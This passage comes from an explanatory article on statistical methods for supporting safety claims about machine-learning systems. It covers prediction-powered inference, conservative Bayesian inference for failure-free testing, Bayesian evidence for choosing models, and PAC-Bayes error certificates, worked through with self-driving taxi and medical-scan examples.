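| Wrong verdicts | 18 | 80 |
| Estimate with 95% interval | 5.3% ± 0.8 points | 5.3% ± 1.8 points |

Human labels alone would give 5.0% ± 1.4 points. Adding the good labeller narrows the interval as much as about 1,600 extra human labels would. The poor labeller is right 92% of the time, but using it makes the interval wider than if the company had ignored it. When errors are rare, a labeller has to be wrong less often than the model it is checking. Checking a perception model that misses one pedestrian in a thousand would therefore take an exceptionally good labeller, and the only reason to expect one may be that the labeller can see what happened afterwards.

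*PPI++* (2023) protects against poor labellers. It multiplies the machine's verdicts by a weight λ in both sums and chooses λ from the data. Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimator, and setting λ = 0 uses human labels alone. For the poor labeller above, the best λ is about 0.08, and the interval returns to roughly ± 1.4 points, so the company does no worse than with human labels alone, but barely any better.

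The method assumes that the human-labelled scenes are a random sample from the same population as the machine-labelled ones. If people check only daytime scenes, they measure the machine labeller's daytime bias, and the correction will be wrong at night. A company can check for this problem by comparing how often the machine labeller flags scenes in the two sets. A large difference suggests that the two sets differ, though similar rates don't prove that the labeller's bias is the same in both.

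The labeller must also not be trained on the scenes used to measure its bias. For cases where the few human labels are needed for both training and measuring bias, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a variant based on cross-validation. The labels are split into folds, and each fold is used to correct a labeller trained on the other folds. Zrnic and Candès found this consistently more powerful than reserving some of the labels for training.

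Very rare errors are harder to estimate. If one scanned patient in a hundred is ill and the hospital's classifier misses 5% of them, it misses one patient in every 2,000 scanned. A random human-labelled sample of 1,000 scans will contain no misses about 61% of the time. If the labeller also raises no false flags in that sample, the correction and its estimated variance are both zero, and the interval is far too narrow. By the rule of three, 1,000 scans without a disagreement are still consistent with a disagreement rate of up to about 0.3%, six times the rate the hospital is trying to measure.

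Angelopoulos and colleagues demonstrated the method on data from fields such as astronomy, genomics and remote sensing. For a safety claim, it suits the taxi company better than the hospital, at least for errors common enough to show up in a human-labelled sample.

### Adding a prior belief, under the least favourable assumptions

Suppose each taxi has a simple back-up system that stops the car when the main software fails. Engineers are 90% confident that the back-up fails at most once in 10,000 activations. The company then runs 1,000 test activations without a failure and wants to claim a failure rate below one in 1,000. The test alone is too short, since making that claim with 95% confidence would take 2,995 failure-free activations.

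Bayesian inference can combine the engineers' belief with the test results, but it normally needs a complete prior, a probability for every possible failure rate, and the engineers have only one number. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that filling in the rest with a convenient curve adds beliefs that nobody can defend, and that these can dominate the answer when a test has few or no failures. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, considers every prior that fits the stated belief and reports the result from the least favourable one.

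Write X for the unknown failure rate, and suppose the engineers believe that X is at most ε with probability θ. They want to claim that X is at most p, a looser limit than ε. As before, the chance of n cases without a failure is (1 − x)ⁿ at a failure rate of x. Bayes' rule then gives

Pr(X ≤ p, given no failures) = G / (G + B)

G is the average of (1 − x)ⁿ under the prior, counting only rates up to p, and B is the same for rates above p. The least favourable prior makes G as small and B as large as the belief allows:

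1. The belief puts probability θ on rates between 0 and ε. Since (1 − x)ⁿ falls as x rises, G is smallest if all of this probability sits at ε.
2. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, lies somewhere above ε. Any of it between ε and p would support the claim, so the least favourable prior puts all of it above p.
3. Above p, a system is most likely to pass the test if its rate is only just above p, so that is where the rest goes.

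The confidence in the claim is therefore at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

For the back-up system, (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.905 and (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.368. With θ = 0.9 the formula gives 0.814 / (0.814 + 0.037), or about 96%. If the engineers had been only 50% confident, the same test would give about 71%.

Zhao and colleagues applied this to the RAND benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Their imagined company aims for a death rate 100 times lower and has some prior confidence that it has achieved this. The table gives the testing needed for 95% confidence in both examples. The middle row and the activation counts follow from the formula.

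| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Failure-free activations, to claim under 1 in 1,000 | Death-free miles, to claim no more than the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 476 million |
| 50% | 3,270 | 273 million |
| 90% | 830 | 69 million |

Without a prior belief, the required mileage was 275 million miles, although the 95% in that calculation was not the probability that the fleet is safe, whereas here it is. The comparison still shows how much the required mileage depends on the prior, and an assessor who was already 95% sure that the fleet was safe would not need to test at all.

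The same is true of the classifier. If the hospital team is 90% confident that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, and the classifier then finds the disease in all 20 test patients, the team's confidence in a miss rate below 1% rises only to 91.5%, so nearly all of that confidence existed before the test.

### What could justify the prior belief

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with the fraction of earlier systems, among those that passed similar checks, that proved as safe as intended over long use. Failure-free simulation could strengthen the belief, to the extent that engineers trust the simulator. Zhao and colleagues think the case is strongest for simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, because engineers can verify these by established methods. The back-up that stops the taxi might be one. A neural network that reads scans has no comparable track record of verification,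 so 90% confidence in a very low miss rate would be hard to defend. The evidence for the belief must also be separate from the test, or the assessor counts it twice.

No amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than the engineers' goal, because their belief is consistent with the system only just meeting it. Claims close to the goal also need a lot of testing. If the imagined company aimed for a death rate 10% below the human one instead of 99% below, it would still need to drive about 685 million death-free miles, even with 90% prior confidence.

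A single failure can undo most of the benefit. To claim fewer than 4.12 deaths per billion miles with 90% prior confidence, the company would need about 186 million miles if there were no deaths, but 3.88 billion if there were one. The requirement rises so much because, under the least favourable prior after a death, a safe fleet would almost never have one. Zhao and colleagues had to set a floor for the death rate, and chose one per million billion miles. A floor a thousand times higher would reduce the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles, so the result depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure directly.

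It is also a mistake to reuse a least favourable prior for a different question. For the back-up system, with 90% prior confidence and 100 failure-free activations, the prior that is worst for the claim "at most one in 1,000" gives an expected failure rate of 0.00018. Another prior consistent with the same 90% confidence gives 0.00049, because it puts the remaining probability on a much worse system that could still have passed so short a test.

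For a software update or a new city, the assessor also has to judge how likely it is that the change did not increase the risk. Suppose the company has already driven 69 million death-free miles in the first city. If it is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, it needs no further miles there. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million, and at 80%, about 170 million. The last figure is more than the first city required because the engineers' original belief was about the first city, and it applies to the second only as far as they trust the comparison.

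All these figures, like the RAND calculation, assume a constant failure rate. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, objects that the rate changes with traffic and weather, so a fleet can meet its target by driving mostly on easy roads. If a taxi fleet caused one death per 100 million miles on dry roads and 20 on snow, its overall rate would be 1.19 with 1% of its miles on snow, but 4.8 in a city where 20% were.

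Popov would estimate a separate failure rate for each condition and weight it by how often a car meets that condition. He illustrated this with invented data because the accident databases he examined lacked the necessary detail. Cars may also have driven very few miles in some conditions, such as snow.

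## Choosing between models by Bayesian evidence

The hospital team could use a small network or a large one, and each has settings to choose, such as how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero. Developers usually compare the candidates on a validation set, but a team with 60 diseased patients would rather train on all of them. Bayesian evidence lets the team rank the candidates using only the training data.

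### Two ways to read the evidence

A Bayesian model M has a prior p(w) over its parameters w, and a formula p(D | w) for the probability of the data D at each setting of the parameters. For a classifier, the data are the diagnoses, and the scans count as given. The evidence, or marginal likelihood, is the average of that probability over the prior:

p(D | M) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

In principle, one can estimate a model's Bayesian evidence by drawing parameters at random from the prior, computing the probability of the training data under each draw, and averaging these probabilities.

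The same number also measures how well the model predicts each training case from the ones before it. Take two cases, D₁ and D₂. By Bayes' rule, p(D₁ | w) p(w) equals p(D₁) p(w | D₁), where p(w | D₁) is the posterior after the first case. The integral therefore becomes

p(D₁, D₂ | M) = p(D₁) × ∫ p(D₂ | w) p(w | D₁) dw

and the part after the multiplication sign is the probability the model gives to case 2 once it has learned from case 1. Repeating the step for n cases gives

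p(D | M) = p(D₁) × p(D₂ | D₁) × … × p(Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₙ₋₁)

Each training case acts as a test case before the model learns from it. Memorising diagnoses does not raise a classifier's evidence, because the classifier has to predict each diagnosis before seeing it.

A coin shows both readings at work. Suppose someone tosses it ten times and gets seven heads. One model says that the coin is fair. The other allows any probability of heads θ between 0 and 1, with a uniform prior. The fair-coin model gives the observed sequence a probability of (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024. For the free-bias model, averaging over the prior gives

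∫ θ⁷ (1 − θ)³ dθ = 7! × 3! / 11! = 1/1,320

To get the same figure from predictions, start with the uniform prior and update it after each toss. The probability of heads on the next toss is then (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2). If the seven heads came first, the product is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 × 1/9 × 2/10 × 3/11 = 1/1,320

Any other order gives the same product. The evidence favours the fair coin by 1,320 to 1,024, or about 1.3 to 1. Someone who thought the two models equally plausible beforehand should now be 56% sure that the coin is fair.

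### The penalty for flexibility

The fair coin wins even though the other model contains a better explanation. If θ is 0.7, the observed sequence is 2.28 times as probable as it is with a fair coin. But the evidence averages over all values of θ, and many of them fit badly. When the posterior has a single peak, a rough formula is

evidence ≈ probability of the data at the best-fitting parameters × (width of the posterior / width of the prior)

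The fraction in brackets is called the Occam factor, after the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. It is small when a model starts with a wide range of possibilities and the data rule most of them out.

With 70 heads in 100 tosses, the result reverses:

| | 7 heads in 10 | 70 heads in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| How much better the best bias fits than a fair coin | 2.28 times | 3,745 times |
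| Occam factor | 0.341 | 0.114 |
| Winner by evidence | Fair coin, 1.3 to 1 | Free bias, 430 to 1 |

The penalty is about three times as severe with 100 tosses, but the advantage in fit has grown far more. Under the free-bias model, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is equally likely, so 70 heads has a probability of about 1%, compared with 0.0023% under the fair-coin model.

### How to compute it for a neural network

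For a network with millions of parameters, averaging over random draws is hopeless, because practically none of the draws would fit the data. In 1992 the physicist David MacKay proposed using Laplace's method instead, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on the trained parameters w*. The estimate is

log p(D | M) ≈ log p(D, w*) − ½ log det(H / 2π)

Here p(D, w*) is the probability of the data at w* multiplied by the prior density there. H is a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply log p(D, w) falls as the parameters move away from w*. A sharper peak means a narrower posterior and therefore a larger penalty.

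For the coin, H is a single number, 10 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 47.6. Laplace's method gives 0.00222 × √(2π / 47.6) = 0.00081, about 7% above the exact evidence of 0.00076. With 100 tosses the error is under 1%. Networks are harder because their posteriors have many separate peaks, and the method covers only the peak that training found.

The matrix H is also very large, with a hundred trillion entries for a network of ten million parameters. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, made the calculation practical by approximating it in two stages. In the first, they replaced the second derivatives with quantities that are easier to compute, using either of two approximations. The generalised Gauss–Newton approximation uses the rate at which each output changes with each parameter. The empirical Fisher approximation uses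 the gradient of each training case's log probability, and needs less computation by a factor of roughly the number of classes.

They then discarded most of the matrix. A Kronecker-factored version keeps only the entries that link parameters within a layer, and builds each layer's block from two much smaller matrices. A diagonal version keeps only each parameter's own curvature, so the determinant is the product of those curvatures. Diagonal approximations worked well for convolutional networks, which pass small filters across an image, although MacKay had thought such approximations "no good".

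Their training algorithm tunes the prior along the way:

1. Give the parameters in each layer a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. Its precision, which is one divided by its variance, starts at 1.
2. Train the network as usual for several epochs, or passes through the training data, to increase log p(D, w).
3. Compute the approximate H and the estimate of the evidence.
4. Keep the network's parameters fixed and adjust each layer's precision in the direction that raises the estimate. The image experiments used 100 of these adjustments every ten epochs.
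5. Go back to step 2 until training ends, then record the final estimate.
6. Do the same for every candidate architecture and choose the one with the highest estimate.

A high precision pulls a layer's parameters strongly towards zero, so step 4 replaces the trial-and-error tuning that developers usually do on a validation set. Immer and colleagues tuned up to about 400 such settings in one run. With the Kronecker-factored version, a run took about twice as long as ordinary training, and cross-validation could have tried only two settings in that time.

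They tested the ranking on about 40 networks for each of three image collections. On CIFAR10 and its hundred-class version, CIFAR100, they compared convolutional networks with residual networks, which add shortcuts between layers. The rank correlation between evidence and test accuracy was 97% on both, where 100% would mean identical rankings. On FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothes, it was 69%. They suggest that this was lower because the evidence was often highest for a much smaller network rather than a slightly more accurate one.

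The 97% correlation was measured across CIFAR networks that ranged from 2 to 64 in width and from 1 to 110 layers in depth. A developer usually has to choose between the five best networks, which is harder than telling a tiny network from a large one. The choice of approximation also matters. For a convolutional network on CIFAR10, tuning by evidence with the Kronecker-factored approximation gave 80.5% accuracy, against 77.4% with cross-validation. For a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, the diagonal empirical Fisher approximation gave 85.7%, against 88.1% with cross-validation.

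### Why a good model can have low evidence

The width of the prior can decide the winner even when it hardly affects the trained model. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, generated 100 noisy points from a straight line and computed the log evidence for a constant, a line and a quadratic curve. They varied the prior variance of every coefficient except the intercept:

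| Prior variance | Constant | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −158.82 | −155.57 | −156.12 |
| 1 | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| 10,000 | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |

The evidence favours the line under the two smaller prior variances. Under the largest, it favours the constant by about 7 to 1, even though the constant is the wrong model. A hundred points determine the slope well under all three priors, so the line's predictions for new points barely change. But raising the variance from 1 to 10,000 makes the prior 100 times as wide, which shrinks the Occam factor and reduces the line's evidence by a factor of about 95. An analyst who picks a very wide prior to seem neutral is in effect favouring the simplest model.

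*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that evidence should be sensitive to the prior, because it measures how probable the data were under that prior. The paper objects to developers using evidence to judge how well a model will predict new cases after training. Evidence is a product of successive predictions, and the first few come from a model that has learned almost nothing, yet they count as much as the last few. A model that begins badly and learns fast can therefore have low evidence and still be the best one to use.

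One demonstration used 100 noisy points from a curve that summed sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies. One candidate model had all nine frequencies and the other had only three, and both had a prior variance of 1 for every coefficient. The nine-frequency model fitted the true curve much better, but its log evidence was 28.9, against 53.8 for the three-frequency model, or odds of about 65 billion to 1 in favour of the worse model.

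Averaged over many orderings of the data, the nine-frequency model made the better predictions once it had seen 50 points. However, it had predicted the early points so poorly that its evidence did not exceed the other model's until 297 points. Anyone choosing by evidence with between 50 and 296 points would have picked the wrong model. This happened because the prior did not reflect that the higher frequencies in the true curve tended to have much smaller coefficients. When Lotfi and colleagues built this into the prior, the nine-frequency model's fit hardly changed, but its evidence rose to about the level of the other model's.

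They found a similar problem in 25 convolutional and residual networks, using Laplace's method and a setup like that of Immer and colleagues. With the prior precision fixed at 100, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate on test images. At 0.1 and 0.001, which give much wider priors, the correlation became increasingly negative, so a developer choosing by evidence would have tended to pick the less accurate networks. Changing the precision had little effect on the networks' accuracy.

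Some of this reversal probably comes from Laplace's method, which penalises networks for having many parameters and covers only one peak of the posterior. But the wave example used exact evidence, so better approximations alone would not solve the problem.

High evidence can be misleading too. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, a coin model that fixes θ at 0.7 would beat the fair coin by 3,745 to 1 and incur no penalty for flexibility. That ratio would strongly support the model if someone had proposed 0.7 before the first toss, but not if they had chosen it afterwards to match the results. Lotfi and colleagues produced the same effect by letting a small neural network set the centre of the prior and training that network to maximise the evidence. The resulting model matched its 50 training points but made confident, wrong predictions beyond them.

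### Tuning the prior layer by layer

The reversal among the 25 networks does not contradict the 97% correlation, because it occurred with a fixed prior precision, whereas Immer and colleagues' algorithm tunes one for each layer. When Lotfi and colleagues also tuned one for each layer, the correlation between evidence and accuracy became positive. With a single tuned precision for the whole network, it was positive across all 25 networks but still negative among the convolutional ones alone. MacKay had noticed the benefit of a separate precision for each layer thirty years earlier, in much smaller networks.

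Lotfi and colleagues reply that the choice to tune the prior by layer does not come from the theory. Tuning too little can leave the correlation negative, while tuning the centre and width of the prior for every parameter would let the model overfit. This objection is serious for the hospital because researchers determined how much tuning works by checking accuracy on thousands of labelled test images. The hospital would have to assume that the same tuning suits its scans.

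### Leaving out the early predictions

The other response is to drop the early factors from the product. Conditional evidence is the probability that a model gives to the later cases after it has learned from the first m − 1:

log p(Dₘ, …, Dₙ | D₁, …, Dₘ₋₁)

In the wave example, with m = 85, the better model, which had nine frequencies, scored 28.9, and the three-frequency model scored 11.45. Among the 25 networks, conditional evidence was positively correlated with accuracy for both narrow and wide priors. The main exceptions were the largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident, so they gave very low probabilities to the right answer when they were wrong. Correcting their confidence brought them closer to the trend.

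The drawback is that Lotfi and colleagues' method of computing it for networks needs a validation set. They trained each network on 80% of the training data, used 5% to adjust the width of the approximate posterior, and scored the network on the remaining 15%. The hospital would train on 48 of its 60 diseased patients, use three for the adjustment, and compare networks on the other nine. It could then retrain the best network on all 60, but it could also do that after ordinary validation.

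Fong and Holmes had already shown how close the two approaches are. Suppose an analyst leaves out p of the n cases, trains on the rest, and records the average log probability that the model gives to each case left out. Let S(p) be the average of this score over every possible choice of p cases. They proved that

log p(D | M) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

Ordinary evidence is therefore a sum of cross-validation scores over all sizes of test set. These range from S(1), which tests the model after it has learned from all but one case, to S(n), which tests it before it has learned from any and so measures only how well the analyst chose the prior. Fong and Holmes suggest omitting the terms with little training data, for instance by starting to score only after the model has learned from 10% or 50% of the cases. In their line example, this method picked the right model under all three priors.

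A developer can train on every case and accept a ranking that depends on the prior, or hold some cases back to reduce that dependence. Lotfi and colleagues accept that conditional evidence resembles cross-validation and do not consider this a weakness. They found that validation loss tracked test accuracy about as well as conditional evidence did, provided the predictions were averaged over the posterior. They see the main advantage of conditional evidence as letting developers use gradients to tune thousands of settings at once. *On Bayesian Model Selection*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR, found that a score closely related to cross-validation is often the more reliable guide to generalisation.

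### Newer methods without a validation set

Two recent methods start from a variational bound instead of Laplace's method. Developers choose a simple distribution q over the parameters and maximise

(average log probability of the training data under q) − KL(q, prior)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. The result is a lower bound on the log evidence, so maximising it is a way to tune q and the prior together, though this often works badly in large networks. In *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2025) fine-tuned a network with over a million parameters on 1,000 CIFAR10 images, and maximising this bound gave a test accuracy of only 28.6%.

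They traced the failure to an imbalance between the two terms. The divergence adds up a contribution from each of the D parameters, while the fit adds up contributions from only N training cases. If q is a bell curve with the same width in every direction, the cheapest solution is to leave it close to the prior and ignore the data. For a regression model in which the prior variance is 1, they proved that the best variance for q is approximately

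D / (D + N × r)

where r is the signal variance divided by the noise variance. With a million parameters, 60 cases and r = 10, this is 0.9994, so the model has learned almost nothing.

Their data-emphasised objective multiplies the fit by D/N. The best variance is then 1 / (1 + r) regardless of the number of parameters, which gives 0.09 in the same example. For the network trained on 1,000 images, the new objective raised accuracy from 28.6% to 87.3%.

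The new method is also faster. On the full CIFAR10 training set, the usual search took 88.5 hours. It covered 36 combinations of prior settings with four learning rates each, and held out a fifth of the data for validation. The new method took 2.2 hours without a validation set, and the algorithm of Immer and colleagues took 4.7 hours. Across image and text tasks, some with as few as 100 training examples, Harvey and colleagues report that the new method was at least as accurate as the slower searches when data were scarce, and similarly accurate when data were plentiful.

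However, multiplying the fit by D/N means that the objective no longer estimates the evidence for the data in hand. This weighting is equivalent to counting every case D/N times, which for the network above means more than 1,000 copies of each image. In a small regression example, the model's predictions were overconfident far from the training data. Harvey and colleagues say that the weighting needs a firmer theoretical basis. The method can tune only continuous settings that appear in the prior or in the formula for the data's probability. Learning rates still need separate runs, though developers can use the training objective to choose between them.

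Developers often enlarge a training set with altered copies of each image, for instance by rotating it. Treating the copies as independent cases counts the same evidence more than once and makes the model too confident. The alterations can also change the right answer, as when a large rotation turns a 9 into a 6. *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (Matymov, Tran and colleagues, 2025) averages over the altered versions, so that each original image counts once, and uses a variational bound to learn how large the alterations should be. In its experiments on images and text, this gave better calibration than fixed alterations or none.

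Both groups still needed labelled test data to show that their methods work. A developer without such data can use either method, but has to assume that results from photographs and news articles also hold for scans or street scenes.

### What the hospital can do with a ranking

Evidence is better justified when the models are competing scientific explanations, because then the prior is part of what researchers want to test. *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control* (Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Diffusion MRI records how water molecules scatter in the brain, and several models of the tissue could explain a given signal. Gloeckler and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated signals to estimate how probable each tissue model is, then applied it to real brain scans. Evidence penalises complexity as the prior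 defines it, which may not suit the task, so users can adjust how strongly the prior favours simple models without retraining the network.

The hospital's classifier raises a further difficulty, because evidence counts every patient equally. Suppose the team trains on 60 diseased and 5,940 healthy patients and compares two networks by the probability they give to each correct diagnosis before learning from it:

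| | Diseased patients | Healthy patients | Log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 90% | 98% | −126.3 |
| Network B | 50% | 99% | −101.3 |

The evidence favours network B by about 75 billion to 1, although B is far worse at recognising the disease. A one-point gain on thousands of healthy patients outweighs a 40-point drop on 60 ill ones. Laplace's method returns only the total, so the team might not notice that B does worse on ill patients.

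Developers cannot convert a model's log evidence into an error rate. Immer and colleagues estimated the log evidence of a convolutional network on CIFAR10 at −0.967 per training image with a Kronecker-factored approximation and −1.359 with a diagonal empirical Fisher approximation. Test accuracy was 80.5% and 80.2% respectively. The large difference in estimated evidence came almost entirely from the approximation, so developers should compare candidates only under the same one. Under certain conditions, evidence does imply a PAC-Bayes upper limit on the model's average loss, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that this guarantee disappears if developers tune the prior on the same data, as the newer methods do.

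## Bounding the error from the training data

Bayesian evidence can rank the hospital's candidate networks, but it doesn't give an error rate. A PAC-Bayes certificate (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") adds a margin to the training error to give an upper limit on the true error without held-out cases. If many hospitals drew training sets from the same population and each computed a certificate at 95% confidence, at most 5% of them would get a limit below their model's true error.

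### The bound, term by term

The calculation needs two probability distributions over a network's parameters. The developers fix the prior P before they see the data, and training produces the posterior Q. Developers may choose any distribution for Q, even one that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule, and usually take a bell curve centred on the trained parameters.

Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, describe one of the tightest versions, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training cases, every posterior Q satisfies

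kl(training error of Q, true error of Q) ≤ [KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n / δ)] / n

- The two errors of Q are averages over networks drawn at random from Q.
- The function kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) measures the gap between two error rates. It is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. The certificate is the largest true error p that still satisfies the inequality, and a computer finds it numerically.
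- KL(Q, P) is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior. If both distributions are bell curves of the same width σ in every direction, it equals the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ².
- The term ln(2√n / δ) is the price of confidence. For 1,000 cases and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) it is about 7.1.

The proof is short, and it shows why the prior has to come first:

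1. Take one network, chosen without the data. Its training error is seldom far from its true error, and the average of e^(n × kl) over random training sets is at most 2√n.
2. If P does not depend on the data either, the same limit holds after averaging over networks drawn from P. A positive quantity that averages at most 2√n exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ.
3. Switching from P to Q costs at most the divergence: the average of n × kl under Q is no more than KL(Q, P) plus the logarithm of the average in step 2.
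4. The kl between two average error rates is no more than the average kl. Dividing by n gives the bound.

Step 2 fails if the developers centre the prior on parameters that they have already fitted to the same cases. The hospital may centre it on a network trained on public photographs or another hospital's scans. It may also train that network on scans from some of its own patients, provided that it computes the bound using only the other patients' scans. Once the prior is fixed, the bound holds for every posterior simultaneously, so developers can train a network to minimise the bound on its own error.

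The certificate covers a randomised model, so a hospital would have to draw fresh parameters from Q for each new scan. It does not cover a single fixed network, such as one that a company loads into all its taxis. A certificate of 7% would allow half the networks drawn from Q to have an error rate of 14%, if the other half made no errors. A majority vote over many draws is safer, because it can be wrong only on cases that at least half the draws get wrong, which limits its error rate to twice the average.

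### A certificate and a test on 1,000 cases

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 training cases, a training error of 2%, and a divergence of 20. At 95% confidence the right-hand side of the bound is (20 + 7.1)/1,000 = 0.027, and the largest true error that satisfies the inequality is about 7.1%. The divergence matters a great deal:

| Divergence between posterior and prior | Upper limit on true error |
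|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% |
| 20 | 7.1% |
| 100 | 15.8% |
| 500 | 45.2% |

If the classifier had instead made 20 errors on 1,000 held-out cases, the binomial bound would give a limit of about 2.9%.

This comparison favours the test in two ways. The test uses 1,000 labelled cases beyond those used for training, whereas the certificate reuses the 1,000 training cases. The comparison also assumes that the classifier would make only 20 errors on new cases, although training error usually understates true error. However, the test applies to a single fixed classifier, which is what most developers want to use.

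A fairer comparison gives both methods 1,000 cases in total. The developers could train on 500 and test on the other 500. Ten errors in the test would give a limit of about 3.4%. Training on half the data would probably make the classifier worse, but even if it made as many as 25 errors, an error rate of 5%, the test would give a lower limit than the certificate.

The hospital wants a limit on its miss rate, so only the 60 diseased patients count towards n. If the randomised classifier misses none of them in training and the divergence is zero, the certificate is 9.1%. But zero divergence means that the classifier learned nothing from the hospital's patients. With a divergence of 5 the certificate is 16.4%, and with 20 it is 34.9%. If the hospital instead set aside 20 of the diseased patients for testing and the classifier missed none, the limit would be 13.9%, so the certificate is better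 only if the divergence is below about 3.2. To certify a miss rate below 1% with no training misses and a divergence of 20, the hospital would need about 2,750 diseased patients, compared with 299 for a test with no misses.

### How the bounds stopped being useless

For a long time, bounds computed for neural networks were vacuous, meaning that they limited the error rate to some figure above 100%. The network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels helps to explain why. It got about 90% of new images wrong, despite having the same architecture and training error as the version trained on true labels. A bound that depends only on architecture and training error is the same for both versions, so it can't be below about 90% for either, however accurate the version trained on true labels is. A PAC-Bayes bound can be lower for that version, because fitting random labels moves the posterior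 further from the prior.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed such a bound in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained a network to separate handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, using the MNIST dataset. They then replaced each trained parameter with a random draw from a bell curve centred on its value, and adjusted the curves' centres and widths to lower the bound. The resulting bound on the error was about 16%, while the randomised network got about 3% of test images wrong. A bound of 16% would be too high for a safety-critical model, but it was the first informative one for a network with several times more parameters than training cases. When the training labels were random, the bound stayed above 100%.

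*Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (2021), by Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, brought the error bounds much closer to the test error by training the prior on part of the data. The posterior can then start from a network that already works and stay close to it. This extended certificates to a network with about ten million parameters, using tens of thousands of CIFAR10 training images.

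How much of this improvement comes from PAC-Bayes is debatable. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor, 2025) points out that the posteriors on CIFAR10 barely differed from the priors and performed no better. The developers had in effect trained a network on some of the images and tested it on the others. When the posterior equals the prior, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is a loose test bound. With 20 errors in 1,000 cases, it gives 4.2%, while the binomial bound gives 2.9%.

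García-Pérez and colleagues therefore measured how low the certified error could be without training the prior on data. On all ten MNIST digits, their best certificates limited the error to about 31.5%. In one run with a certificate of 33.5%, the randomised network misclassified 16.3% of test images. A single network with parameters at the centre of the posterior misclassified only 9.6%, but the certificate did not cover it. On CIFAR10, where guessing is wrong 90% of the time, the best certificate was 73.8%, for a network of four layers and about 10,000 parameters. Networks with nine or more layers still gave vacuous bounds.

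According to an October 2025 assessment, the best certificates for neural networks are "significantly weaker" than estimates from splitting the data into training and test sets. The assessment attributes this weakness to the divergence, which tends to grow with the number of parameters even when the network needs only a few of them for the task.

### Can a certificate replace a test set when data are scarce?

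Certificates should have an advantage over test sets when data is scarce, because holding out a test set removes cases that training badly needs. Foong and colleagues investigated how tight each kind of bound could be with 30 or 60 cases. They generated artificial tasks in which a classifier sorts points on a line into two classes. They trained a neural network on 80,000 of these tasks to act as the learning algorithm and produce classifiers with the lowest possible bounds. They repeated this for several PAC-Bayes bounds and for test bounds, then compared the results on 1,024 new tasks at 90% confidence.

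The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound, a common approximation to the binomial test bound. The binomial bound itself was tighter still. It did best when the algorithm trained on 40% of the cases and tested on 60%, which for 30 cases means 12 and 18. Foong and colleagues also studied a broad family that includes most PAC-Bayes bounds in use. They proved that when the posterior equals the prior, no bound in this family can be tighter than the Chernoff bound, so none can match the binomial bound.

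But the test-set approach, which gave the best guarantee, produced worse classifiers. With 40% of the cases used for training or for the prior, their true error was about twice that of the classifiers from the PAC-Bayes approach. A regulator who looks only at the guarantee would prefer a classifier that harms more patients. The hospital could reasonably choose the better classifier, but it would then have a weaker claim to put in its safety case.

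Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion about the guarantees. They call a network self-certified if it uses all the available data both to learn and to certify its performance. They took four public datasets with 3,751 to 11,183 cases, deleted up to 98% of each at random, and trained small networks on the rest. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on 90% of the remaining cases and tested them on the other 10%. When they deleted at least three quarters of the data, the certificates were clearly tighter than the Chernoff and binomial test bounds. On the two smallest datasets, Spambase and Bioresponse, the test bounds reached 70% to 80%, while the certificates stayed below 20% and 50% respectively.

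Much of this gap comes from the small size of the test sets. Spambase had been reduced to 92 cases, so its test set had about nine. At the 96.5% confidence level that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used, even a classifier that made no errors on nine cases would have an upper bound of about 31% on its error rate, so no learning method could have produced a good test bound. If they had held out half the cases, four errors in 46 would have given a bound of about 20%, close to the certificate. They say that their conclusions may depend on the share held out, and they report similar results when they held out 20%, but that is still only 18 cases.

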